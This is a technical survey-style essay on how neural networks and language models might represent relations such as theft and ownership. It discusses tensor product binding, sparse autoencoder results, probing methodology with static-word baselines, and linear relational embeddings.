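Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives each role a vector of its own. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network multiplies every number in f by every number in r, and the resulting grid is the tensor product f ⊗ r. To represent a whole event, the network adds up the grids:

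theft = Ann ⊗ taker + Bob ⊗ owner

With taker = (1, 0) and owner = (0, 1), the grids are easy to read:

| | Theft: taker | Theft: owner | Recovery: taker | Recovery: owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bob** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying a grid by the taker's role vector picks out its first column, which is Ann for the theft and Bob for the recovery. Smolensky calls this unbinding and proves it can be exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

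If the role vectors are similar, the simple method makes mistakes. Suppose the owner's role vector is instead (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the taker's. Multiplying the theft grid by (1, 0) now gives Ann + 0.6·Bob. Smolensky shows that, in general, the amount of the wrong filler in the result is proportional to that cosine. A network can remove the error by multiplying by (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the owner's vector, but it has to learn this correction.

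A model could easily make this kind of mistake about ownership. People usually have the things they own, so a model might learn similar vectors for "owner" and "possessor". In a story about a stolen bike, its readout of the owner would then include a small component of the thief's vector.

Another drawback of tensor products is their size. The tensor product of two vectors of 4,096 numbers has nearly 17 million, far more than a hidden state can hold, so networks would have to compress the product. *Vector symbolic architectures* are a family of schemes for doing this, but they usually recover the fillers only approximately. If the roles are fixed vectors and the compression is linear, this is equivalent to giving each role its own matrix, so a linear classifier still can't identify the thefts. Smolensky describes the same limit for two-letter strings. No way of representing the letters in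 their positions can make ax, bx, ay and by all linearly independent, because ax and by together contain the same letters in the same positions as ay and bx.

The grid can become ambiguous when a passage describes several events. Suppose that Ann takes Bob's bike and Cal takes Dee's. Adding the grids for the two events gives a grid with Ann and Cal as takers and Bob and Dee as owners, which is also the grid for Ann taking Dee's bike and Cal taking Bob's. Smolensky avoids this ambiguity by building the other participant into the role. Ann would fill the role "takes from Bob", and her vector would be bound directly to his.

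Binding the two people directly also makes theft easy to detect. The grid for Ann ⊗ Bob has its only 1 off the diagonal, and the grid for Bob ⊗ Bob has its only 1 on the diagonal. A linear probe can therefore detect theft by summing the diagonal, which gives 0 for every theft and 1 for every recovery. However, this method needs a separate pattern for each pair of people, so a thousand people require a million patterns.

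Some evidence suggests that small networks learn to use role vectors without being designed to. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to copy or reverse lists of six numbers. They then fitted a compressed tensor product, with numbers as fillers and positions as roles, to the networks' final hidden states. The fit explained 94% of the variance on average. When they replaced the final hidden states with the fitted vectors, the networks still produced the right list 99.97% of the time.

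The evidence from larger models is weaker. The same formula explained over 60% of the variance in three language models' hidden states for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". In *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues report signs of similar operations, while Wattenberg and Viégas cite a largely negative result for CLIP, a model of images and text. Even a perfect fit would not explain how a model represents theft, because Zhang and McCoy's formula adds a separate contribution for each role. Changing the taker from Ann to Bob therefore shifts the vector by the same amount whether or not Bob owns the bike. Any record that the taker and the owner are the same person would have to be in the part of the hidden state that the formula doesn't explain.

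### References from one token to another

A transformer keeps a hidden state for every token, so it doesn't have to fit a whole event into one vector. The token "bike" could point to its owner by carrying a vector for the position of "Bob" in the text. Alternatively, the two tokens could share an identifier. In Wattenberg and Viégas's notation, a fixed matrix extracts each token's identifier, and two tokens belong together if their identifiers are nearly equal. Wattenberg and Viégas cite studies that found signs of both methods in pretrained models.

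For the bike sentences, suppose that Ann's identifier is (1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 1). The token "took" could carry the taker's identifier, and "bike" the owner's. In the theft, Ann takes Bob's bike, so the dot product of the two identifiers is 0. In the recovery, Bob takes his own bike, so both identifiers are (0, 1) and their dot product is 1. The same comparison would work for any two people. A transformer is well equipped to make it, because attention heads use dot products to determine which tokens to copy from.

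The identifiers can change from passage to passage without changing the dot products. In the next passage, for example, Ann's could be (0.6, 0.8) and Bob's (−0.8, 0.6). This makes the method flexible but hard for researchers to detect, because no direction in the space means "owned by Bob" in every passage. A dictionary of features learned from thousands of passages might therefore contain no features related to ownership, even though the model tracks it accurately.

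### Echo features and missed relations

If models bind participants in these ways, methods that look for features one at a time could find too many or too few. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss both problems.

Suppose that a network has m features and stores pairs in the form x + Ay. A method that breaks hidden states down into feature vectors will probably find 2m vectors, the m originals and a copy of each multiplied by A. These copies, called *echo features*, stand for the same concepts in another position. In sentences about a theft, a researcher might find one direction for Ann as taker, another for Ann as owner and a third for Ann as holder, with nothing to indicate that all three represent Ann.

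Concepts such as ownership can have echoes too. Suppose an attention layer adds information about the previous token to each token, as t + A·t(previous). If the token "owns" has the vector v(ownership), the next token receives A·v(ownership), and a probe trained only on that next token would predict ownership well from this second vector. Removing the second vector might change the model's answers little, however, because the original is still there. Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy and use toxic content as their example.

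Echoes could also help researchers. If a single matrix mapped one large set of features onto another, that would be strong evidence that the model uses role matrices, and the matrix would help them sort the duplicates.

Wattenberg and Viégas call the relational information that such methods miss *dark matter*. Tensor products could produce it by creating up to m² combinations from m features, most of them too rare to find in a reasonable amount of data. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" might both be common enough to detect, while "inspiring architecture" is not. Identifiers could produce it because their values change from passage to passage. Wattenberg and Viégas stress that these arguments are conjectural and rest on idealised settings. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) later reported a gap of this kind in three pretrained models. The researchers could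 decode who did what to whom with about 98% accuracy from the full hidden state, but with less than 60% from a sparse readout in terms of vocabulary words, where guessing gives 50%.

### A small transformer that looks up facts

One of the survey's suggestions was to train small models on tasks that require binding and see which mechanism they learn. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, does this with a two-layer transformer that has attention but lacks the neuron layers of ordinary language models. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a project member's account, appears to describe the same model in more detail.

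Each prompt lists five to eight facts, such as "Alice lives-in Paris", each written as an entity, a relation and a value followed by a comma. The prompt ends with a question that gives a relation and then an entity, and the model has to supply the value. The question puts the relation first so that the model can't answer just by continuing a sequence it has already seen. After 16 million training examples, the model answered every test question correctly.

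The model solves the task in two steps. In the first layer, one attention head writes an address at each comma to identify the fact's entity and relation, and the other head writes the fact's value, called the payload. In the second layer, the head scores each comma by the dot product of its address with the question mark's vector, then copies the payload from the comma with the highest score. The correct comma scored highest in all 8,000 test prompts, by a margin of about 103 over the next-highest score.

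Linear probes confirm that the two heads carry different information. The probes decoded the address from the first head's output with 100% accuracy, but never the value. They decoded the value from the second head's output with 100% accuracy. Changing the addresses shows that the model relies on them. When the researchers put the right address on the wrong comma, the model did not clearly favour either answer. When they also corrupted the address on the right comma, the model strongly favoured the wrong answer.

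The address itself turned out to be almost a plain sum:

address ≈ average + v(entity) + v(relation)

This formula explained 99.8% of the variance among 1,000 combinations of entity and relation. Its least accurate prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.992 with the actual address.

A plain sum failed for the bike but works here for two reasons. First, an entity and a relation can't change places, so "Alice" plus "lives-in" has only one reading, whereas "Ann" plus "Bob" leaves open who took the bike. Second, each fact has its own comma, so the parts of different facts never enter the same sum, and the model uses attention rather than addition between facts.

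To recognise a theft, the model would have to compare two facts. From "Ann takes the bike" and "Bob owns the bike", it could build the addresses Ann + takes and Bob + owns, both with the bike as the payload. It would then have to check that the payloads match and the entities differ, which the lookup task never requires.

The researchers also trained SAEs on the model, whose circuit they already knew. The SAEs reconstructed the hidden states almost perfectly, and the model still solved the task when it used the reconstructions, but the individual latents were less informative. For each entity, relation, value or address, the researchers chose the latent that identified it best and calculated its F1 score, which is 1 if the latent is active on exactly the right inputs.

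| Item | Where the SAE was trained | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Output of the address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of the address head | 0.778 |
| Value | Combined state after the first layer | 0.958 |
| Entity and relation together | Combined state after the first layer | 0.195 |

The workshop paper emphasises the low score for the full address, which a linear probe reads from the same vectors with 100% accuracy. I find that low score less surprising, because the model builds the address by adding an entity and a relation, so a faithful dictionary would list those two parts but not their combination. The SAE also had only 1,024 latents, too few to give one each to 1,000 addresses and 100 values. The score of 0.585 for entities is more worrying, because the entity is a simple part of the sum and the SAE had plenty of room for it. *Investigating Relational Composition*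 describes the result as a small example of the concern about dark matter, not a full case.

An SAE with latents for taking and for another's property but none for theft would likewise be what an additive composite predicts.

### Order stored as size

*Order by Scale*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, studies another small transformer, an attention-only model that has to keep track of order. The model adds the items with different weights, so their relative sizes encode the order. Role matrices would instead give the first and second items different directions.

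If the taker has a weight of 2 and the owner has a weight of 1, Ann taking Bob's bike is (2, 1) and Bob taking Ann's is (1, 2). Ann taking back her own bike is (3, 0), and Bob taking back his is (0, 3). All four points lie on one line, with the thefts between the recoveries, so a single cut-off still can't separate thefts from recoveries.

This method produces no echo features, since Ann has the same direction in both roles. But it makes the strength of a feature ambiguous, because a small value could mean that Ann is the owner or that she is the taker and her feature is only weakly active. If Ann's feature is at 40% of its usual strength when she takes Bob's bike, the sum is (0.8, 1), and Bob looks like the taker. The method therefore suits a tidy artificial task better than a long story in which some characters are more prominent than others.

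When order is stored as size, researchers who record only whether a feature is on or off will also miss it, because the features for Ann and Bob are both on in either order. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, trained SAEs on a model that stores order this way and copies ordered pairs of tokens. One latent's value had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more attention the model paid to the first token than to the second, while 98% of the latents had almost no correlation with this difference. Scaling that latent made the model swap the two tokens in 49.8% of all outputs, and in 77.8% of those where the latent was active. An SAE can therefore capture order stored as size, but researchers have to look at the latents' values, not just which ones are active, to see it.

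### From small transformers to large ones

Researchers can work out almost everything a small model does, and then check whether probes and SAEs give the right answer. They can also use small models to prove that ordinary training can produce a given mechanism. For example, *Order by Scale* showed that an attention-only transformer can learn to store order in relative sizes. Researchers had already reported recurrent networks that store information by size.

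These two small transformers are a poor guide to which mechanism a large model uses. They have similar architectures but learned different methods for different tasks. A language model has to do both kinds of task and many more, so it could well use several methods at once. Unlike an attention-only model, it also has neuron layers, which could turn role-tagged participants into a single theft feature, as the first section described.

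The artificial relations are also much simpler than ownership. "Lives-in" is a single token in the lookup task, and nothing in the training data connects it to having a home, paying rent or receiving post there, so we can use the model to study how a relation attaches to its participants but not whether the relation has parts.

Researchers could build a better model for theft by training it on facts about who takes, owns and permits what, and then having it answer whether a theft took place. The training data should include all four combinations in the table of takers and owners, so that the model can't succeed by learning that Ann is usually the thief. Some pairs of people should appear only in the test. If the model answers correctly for those pairs, researchers could look for the layer in which it compares the taker with the owner, and check whether a direction for theft appears only after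 that layer.

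## What probes find about possession, transfer and wrongdoing

Researchers can use probes to check what information the vectors inside a large language model hold. They have trained probes to predict whether a participant in an event acts willingly, which relation links two nouns, and what kind of moral wrong a sentence describes. All three are somewhat relevant to theft, but none of these probes tested theft itself.

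### How a probe works

To train a probe for changes of ownership, a researcher collects sentences and labels each one 1 if something changes owner and 0 if nothing does. She runs the sentences through the model without altering it and saves a hidden state h for each. The probe gives every hidden state a score:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. A score above zero counts as "yes". Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels as well as possible. If the labels are ratings, the score itself is the prediction.

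A good fit to the training sentences provides almost no evidence. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers gives the probe 2,049 values to adjust, so with only 64 sentences it can nearly always fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test the probe on sentences held out from training.

A probe can still pass a held-out test by memorising words. If "stole" appears in many of the theft sentences in both the training and test sets, the probe only has to detect "stole". A control task measures how well the probe can memorise. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, say 1 for "bicycle" and 0 for "umbrella", keeps those labels the same in both sets, and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real property, it may have memorised vocabulary in both cases.

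Accuracy can also mislead when a property is rare. If only 5% of the participants in a set of sentences change hands, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time but has learned nothing about possession. To compare a probe for change of possession with one for awareness, the metric must account for how common each property is.

Even a probe that passes all these tests doesn't show that the model uses the information. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) describes a related case in BERT, an early language model that reads a whole sentence at once. Other researchers had found two attention heads that seemed to handle the relations between verbs and their participants, but switching them off didn't lower BERT's scores on a standard set of language tasks. BERT may have held the same information elsewhere, or the tasks may not have required it.

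### Probes for willingness and other proto-roles

Researchers can probe for parts of verb meanings using ratings of Dowty's proto-role properties, such as whether a participant acts willingly, is sentient or gets destroyed. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's probe predicted these ratings from two vectors taken from a multilingual version of BERT, one for the verb and one for the participant. For "I saw a cat", it would have to predict how willingly "I" took part in the seeing.

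The probe took a weighted average of each word's vectors across BERT's layers. It learned the weights during training, so they also indicated which layers were most useful. To limit memorising, the researchers used only a single linear step from the vectors to the rating. They concluded that proto-role properties can be extracted from BERT, contrary to earlier reports.

The result suggests that even an early model held some of the information that separates a willing seller from an unwilling victim. But proto-role ratings don't suit theft well. In "Ann stole Bob's bike", the verb's participants are Ann and the bike, and Bob appears only in the phrase "Bob's bike". A probe that rates a verb's participants would not rate Bob, although his unwillingness makes the event a theft. Rewriting the sentence as "Ann stole the bike from Bob" solves this, but many real sentences about theft don't mention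 the victim.

A rating for change of possession applies to the bike but, like Schank's ATRANS, it covers buying and giving as well as stealing. To identify thefts, a researcher would have to combine a probe for change of possession with one for the former holder's willingness.

Kuznetsov and Gurevych also probed for three systems of role labels and found that the choice of system affects the results. PropBank, the coarsest of the three, uses numbered core roles, and a thief and a buyer would normally get the same label, the one for the participant most like an agent. FrameNet has roles specific to each kind of situation, such as Buyer, Seller and Money for a purchase. The English data had 5 PropBank labels and 189 FrameNet labels. A probe could therefore do well on PropBank roles even if the model didn't distinguish stealing from buying, whereas FrameNet roles already depend on that distinction.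 Results from probes for the parts of theft would likewise depend on whether the researcher labelled sentences by the Theft Act or by everyday usage.

Assigning the roles is probably not the obstacle in recent models, since Dawlah and colleagues decoded who did what to whom almost perfectly from full hidden states.

### Relations between two nouns

In "gas lamp", the lamp uses gas, but neither word names that relation. Compounds like this are useful for probing because the probe can't succeed by detecting a verb. Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025) studied 60 of them in *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*. In an earlier study, 34 people had judged how well each of 18 relations fitted each compound, giving each compound a list of 18 numbers.

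For each of the 1,770 possible pairs of compounds, the researchers trained a linear probe on the other 58 compounds and had it predict the lists for the pair left out. The probe passed if its two predictions were closer to the correct lists than to the same lists swapped, so guessing would pass half the time.

The researchers also compared two ways of presenting the nouns. The model read them either together, as in "It is a mountain stream", or separately, as in "It is a mountain" and "It is a stream". For the separate nouns, the researchers averaged the two vectors. If the probe does just as well with these averages, it may be predicting the relation from what each noun usually goes with. For example, "lamp" alone suggests that the other noun is a power source or a place.

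With GPT-2 and a small DeepSeek model, the probe did better when the model had read the nouns together. With Phi-1 and Llama 3.2, the difference between the two conditions was small but statistically significant at many layers. The researchers suggest that these two models had already learned which relations go with which nouns.

Another of their experiments used 300 compounds and no trained probe to test whether compounds with the same relation have more similar vectors, for example whether "gas lamp" is closer to "battery lamp" than to "cabin lamp". Reading the nouns together consistently helped here, and in Llama 3.2 the advantage was significant at almost every layer. However, the highest correlation between similarity and shared relation was only 0.21, so the relation accounted for at most about 4% of the variation in similarity.

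Two of the 18 relations are forms of "has", but Kendrick and colleagues report success for all 18 relations together. "Has" is also broader than ownership, since a picture book has pictures and a family has a car. The results are more useful for designing probe experiments. A researcher who finds that a probe detects theft in "The thief pocketed the wallet" should check whether it performs equally well when "thief" and "wallet" appear in separate sentences.

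### Directions for moral concepts

Theft is a wrong as well as a transfer, and probes can easily detect wrongdoing in models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for the six kinds of moral concern in psychology's moral foundations theory: care and harm, fairness and cheating, liberty and oppression, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. None of the six is theft or property, so although a theft could serve as an example of cheating or harm, the probes would not separate it from other examples.

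Each probe had 32 pairs of sentences for training and 8 for testing. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. On OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the probes classified at least 15 of the 16 test sentences correctly in the first layer.

Reblitz-Richardson was more interested in the probes' weight vectors than in their accuracy. Two probes with similar weights read similar information from the hidden state. The cosine between two weight vectors measures how similar they are, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

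| Probes | Neutral sentences | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral properties, such as tense and sentiment | A matched one for each sentence | 0.013 |
| Six moral foundations | A matched one for each sentence | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral properties | One set shared by all six | 0.53 |

The moral probes share something that the non-moral ones don't, but it may be emotional rather than specifically moral. The moral sentences are probably more emotional than their neutral partners, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test for that. Directions for theft and assault could also overlap because both acts are upsetting, even if they share no component of meaning.

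The 0.53 in the last row shows how easily an experimenter can create an overlap by training all the probes against the same neutral sentences. Each weight vector then includes whatever sets those neutral sentences apart. The directions for taking, owning and stealing would overlap if their probes were trained this way, even if the model represented the three concepts independently.

The most relevant part of the study for theft concerns moral dilemmas, because it tests whether the direction for a complex concept lies close to the directions for its parts. The dilemmas set one foundation against another. In one of them, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more pain, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations and measured how much of its direction lay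 in the plane of the two component directions:

S = ‖projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane‖²

All the directions have length 1, so S is 1 if the dilemma direction is a weighted sum of its two components and 0 if it is perpendicular to both. At the best layer for each pair, S averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes made from two unrelated foundations. Choosing the best layer inflates both figures, but the averages across all layers were still 0.091 and 0.039.

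So the components do contribute, but an S of 0.118 puts the dilemma direction about 70° away from their plane. Reblitz-Richardson takes the remaining 88% as evidence that the model represents the conflict itself, beyond the two foundations. That seems premature, because probe directions are noisy and each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs. When Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the foundation directions from an independent set of vignettes, using a larger model, the old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same squared measure, one direction for care accounts for less than 4% of another direction for care. The second set had only five vignettes per foundation, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a large remainder isn't enough to establish a separate concept. Writing style also contributes to the gap, because the dilemmas are short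 narratives while the other sentences are plain statements.

An experiment on theft would need an upper limit on the expected overlap between directions, as well as a baseline. To estimate that limit, the researcher could train two theft probes on separately written sets of sentences and measure how closely their directions agree. If the two directions overlap barely more with each other than with the plane of taking and owning, a large remainder outside that plane isn't evidence against the additive composite.

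Cosines between whole hidden states are an even poorer guide. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared different vectors for the same sentence in four BERT-family models, including the average over all tokens and the vector of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. In Electra, these two vectors were almost perpendicular, yet linear probes on them had similar average scores for syntax, 0.82 and 0.77. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were close together, but on tasks about word forms, probes scored 0.67 on one and 0.34 on the other.

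These results also complicate the test based on Gentner's story about a debt. That test uses a passage that spreads the facts about Clara's umbrella over several sentences. The hidden states for this passage and for an explicit theft could share a theft feature even if the cosine between them is low. A probe trained on explicit thefts would be a better test than the cosine.

### Could word associations explain the results?

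The moral probes succeeded in the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so they may mostly detect vocabulary. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran four published decoding experiments without a language model to test how much of their results vocabulary alone could explain.

He replaced the hidden states with static word embeddings, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on which other words tend to appear near it. "Sharp", for example, has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". He represented each name or sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, which ignores their order. He then trained the same kind of linear decoder as the original researchers.

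The probes are scored with R² or AUC. R² is the share of the variation that a probe predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| What the probe predicts | Metric | Averaged word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
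| Where a place is | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| When a historical figure died | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Whether a sentence describes pain | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Which of 12 emotions a character feels | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | Not comparable |

The emotion result is the most relevant to theft. The original researchers had asked a model for stories that never named the emotion or used a synonym, so that their probe would have to detect the emotion itself. Barenholtz used stories that a different model had written under the same instructions. Averaged word vectors still predicted the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, because the stories could still include words that usually accompany the banned ones. In a separate set of Reddit comments, removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

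A theft story without "steal", "thief" or "rob" would probably still contain a wallet, a broken lock or a call to the police. The first section proposed using descriptions of theft that avoid its usual vocabulary to distinguish a direction computed from parts from one without parts. Barenholtz's results suggest that this test needs a static baseline, and that the control stories should also include wallets, locks and police.

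The language models did have advantages over static vectors. Static vectors separated pain from intense positive experiences poorly, with an AUC of 0.66–0.71, whereas the original study reports that all 25 of its language models could separate them. For places and dates, most of the advantage came from getting the right country or century. When Barenholtz gave each Wikipedia article its own static vector, so that a name like "Paris" was no longer ambiguous, R² rose to 0.79 for places and 0.80 for years of death, matching Llama-2-7B on years of death but not on places.

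He also removed from Llama-2-7B's hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from the static vectors. This removed at most a third of the variance, but R² for latitude and longitude fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference. The same procedure would work for theft. If a theft probe still succeeds, word associations of this simple kind can't explain all of its success.

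Barenholtz claims that successful decoding doesn't show that language models have models of the world, but he doesn't claim that they lack them. He suggests that researchers report every decoding result alongside a static baseline.

None of his four cases involves a relation, and relations allow a test that places and emotions don't. Compare these two passages:

- The bike belongs to Bob, not Ann. Ann took it.
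- The bike belongs to Ann, not Bob. Ann took it.

Only the first could describe a theft. Both contain the same words the same number of times, so their averaged static vectors are identical, and no probe on those vectors could distinguish them. If a probe on a model's hidden states can, it is using information that depends on word order. The objection is therefore strong against a probe that detects whether a text is *about* theft, and much weaker against one that detects who took what from whom.

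### What would count as evidence of parts

High accuracy from a theft probe would be compatible with all four hypotheses from the first section, even if the probe beat a static baseline. A better test is whether a probe for one part of theft, such as ownership, works on thefts when its training data contained none. A researcher could train an ownership probe on sentences about buying, inheriting and lending, then apply it to sentences about theft without retraining it.

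Theft is a good test case because the victim still owns the stolen object. If the probe has learned to track an object's holder instead of its owner, it will pick the thief. The lending sentences in the training data help prevent the probe from learning to track the holder, since a borrower also holds something that belongs to someone else.

Success would count against a model in which every verb has its own unrelated direction. Suppose that borrowing, buying and stealing have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a researcher trains a probe for taking on borrowing and buying alone. The simplest probe would have the weights

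w = v(borrowing) + v(buying)

It would give borrowing and buying a score of 1 and stealing a score of 0, so it would miss every theft.

But if the directions are only similar, the probe can succeed even if the model has no feature for taking. With a cosine of 0.5 between any two of them, borrowing and buying score 1.5 and stealing scores 1, so a cut-off of 0.75 would count stealing as taking. The similarity could come from anything the three verbs share, such as appearing near words for money and belongings. To rule this out, the researcher should also test events that resemble theft but involve no taking, such as vandalising a car or envying a neighbour's. If these score high too, the probe is responding to the general subject.

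Holding out a whole kind of event is a much harder test of a probe than holding out random sentences. Barenholtz trained probes to predict coordinates on four continents and tested them on the fifth. No representation did better than guessing the average location, including Llama-2-7B's, which had scored 0.89 on random splits. The analogy isn't exact, because those probes had to predict values outside their training range, while an ownership probe outputs yes or no for both thefts and loans. Even so, if a probe wasn't trained on thefts, a high score on held-out sentences about familiar kinds of event would be weak evidence that it will work on them.

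The scoring method also affects the result. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, probes trained on plain statements often failed as classifiers on the narrative dilemmas, because a change of style shifted all the scores relative to the fixed cut-off. Yet the same probes scored the moral text in each pair above its neutral partner more than 95% of the time. An ownership probe could appear to fail on thefts for the same reason. Checking whether it scores Bob above Ann as the bike's owner avoids this problem.

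An ownership probe that passed would show that the model records ownership in a similar way in thefts and in other events, but not that the model uses this record to recognise a theft. On Fodor's view, the model could instead recognise the theft first and infer the ownership from it. If probes could read the taking and Bob's ownership several layers before they could read the theft, the model would more likely have inferred the theft from those two facts than the reverse, provided that the wording of the passage didn't reveal the theft from the start.

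## Linear maps that decode relations, and the properties they share

A linear relational embedding (LRE) outputs the other participant in a relation, whereas a probe for changes of ownership outputs a score. Given a model's hidden state for "Miles Davis", the LRE for "plays the instrument" should produce a vector that the model turns into the word "trumpet". Each relation has its own LRE, so researchers can apply one relation's LRE to another relation's subjects to test whether the two relations have anything in common.

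Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton introduced linear relational embeddings (LREs) around 2000 to learn a matrix for each relation. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary language models often behave as if they contained such maps, although nobody designed them to.

### From a subject to an answer

Suppose that a model reads "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the hidden state of the last token of "Miles Davis" at a middle layer. Let o be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. The layers in between turn s into o by a complicated nonlinear function, F. Near any particular subject s₀, a straight-line approximation to this function is

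F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J·(s − s₀)

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries each measure how fast one number in o changes when one number in s changes slightly. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the vectors s and o each have 4,096 numbers, so J has nearly 17 million entries.

An approximation based on Miles Davis alone might fail for other musicians, so Hernandez and colleagues average over eight subjects:

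W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢ·sᵢ

LRE(s) = βWs + b

The slopes come out too small, partly because the model rescales its vectors between layers, and the number β corrects for this. In GPT-J, increasing β from 1 to 2.25 raised the maps' average success rate from 43% to 59%. The researchers only calculate the slopes of the model's own function and don't train the map to give the right answers, as they would a probe.

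Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a slightly different b, which also contains β. This lets them rearrange the formula:

LRE(s) = average of [F(sᵢ) + β·Jᵢ·(s − sᵢ)]

The map starts from the average answer for the example subjects and adds an adjustment for the new subject, multiplied by β. Suppose the average answer for several countries gives "Paris" a score of 3 and "Abuja" a score of 1, and the adjustment for Nigeria is −0.5 for "Paris" and +1 for "Abuja". "Paris" scores higher when β = 1, by 2.5 to 2, but "Abuja" scores higher when β = 2, by 3 to 2.

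Researchers score a map by its *faithfulness*, which is how often its top token matches a target, but they choose different targets. Suppose a model wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the map also outputs "Sydney". Rohweder and colleagues count this as a success, because the map reproduces what the model does. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, count it as a failure, because they compare the map with the correct answer. Hernandez and colleagues use the model's answer as the target but would leave Australia out, because they test only facts the model gets right. All three groups check only the first token of the answer, so "University" counts as a match for "University of Oxford".

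### Why some relations decode better than others

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, covering facts about people and places, common sense, word forms and social stereotypes. In GPT-J, almost half the maps had faithfulness above 60%. The map from an adjective to its superlative reached 93%, and the map from a country to its capital reached 84%. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

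None of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried reached 6% faithfulness in mapping a company to its CEO, although GPT-J itself named 69 CEOs correctly. The least faithful maps tended to be those with people or companies as answers. The researchers suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode the answer linearly at one layer, so it retrieves the name in several steps.

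Another possible explanation is how often the model has read the facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often subjects and their answers appeared in the same stretch of training text, and compared these counts with causality, a second score from Hernandez and colleagues. Causality measures how often running the map backwards gives an edit to s that changes the model's answer. In the OLMo models, the correlation between the counts and causality was 0.82.

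Causality averaged above 0.9 once a relation's subjects and answers had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. This held regardless of the stage of training, so a relation that passed the threshold early usually had a good linear map early.

A model can also recall facts in a way that a single linear map does not capture well. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality for that relation was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

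Rohweder and colleagues argue that the variation depends largely on what the subject's hidden state already contains, and less on the relation. To test this, they built an *entity lens*, which estimates what a model is ready to say about a person, country or company before anyone asks a particular question. For an entity e, it is

lens(e) = average of Jᵢ·(sₑ − sᵢ)

The Jacobians come from a neutral prompt, "{} is known for", filled in with other entities of the same type. The researchers convert the result into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary and look up the position of the model's answer. For the relation "capital of", they would look up "Paris" in the ranking for France. The relation determines which token they look up but doesn't affect the ranking.

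Among 28 relations tested on OLMo-3-7B, the LRE for a country's capital had a faithfulness of 87.5%, compared with 7.5% for a person's father. Across all 28, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the lens score.

| Relation | LRE faithfulness | Typical rank of the answer in the lens | Average number of subjects per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 0.89 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Country → capital | 0.88 | 7 | 1.0 |
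| Athlete → sport | 0.95 | 17 | 63.6 |
| Product → company | 0.68 | 76 | 17.4 |
| Landmark → continent | 0.92 | 270 | 189.4 |
| Person → father | 0.07 | 5,100 | 1.0 |
| Country → currency | 0.40 | 31,000 | 1.3 |
| Company → CEO | 0.05 | 32,000 | 1.0 |

The correlation holds after controlling for two things that could make a relation's answers easy to guess. If thousands of landmarks share seven continents, for example, a map can do well by choosing among a few common tokens. Rohweder and colleagues removed the effect of the number of subjects per answer, and the correlation rose slightly, to 0.76. It rose to 0.78 when they also removed the effect of how common the answer tokens are. Eleven of the relations are about people, but the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject was left out.

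They also checked the lens against the model's own writing. They had the model continue phrases such as "{} is best known for" and recorded how often the text mentioned the answer to each relation. The country was mentioned in 96% of the texts about cities, but the mother in only 10% of those about people. Across the 14 relations they could test this way, relations whose answers were mentioned more often also tended to have those answers in the lens's top five more often.

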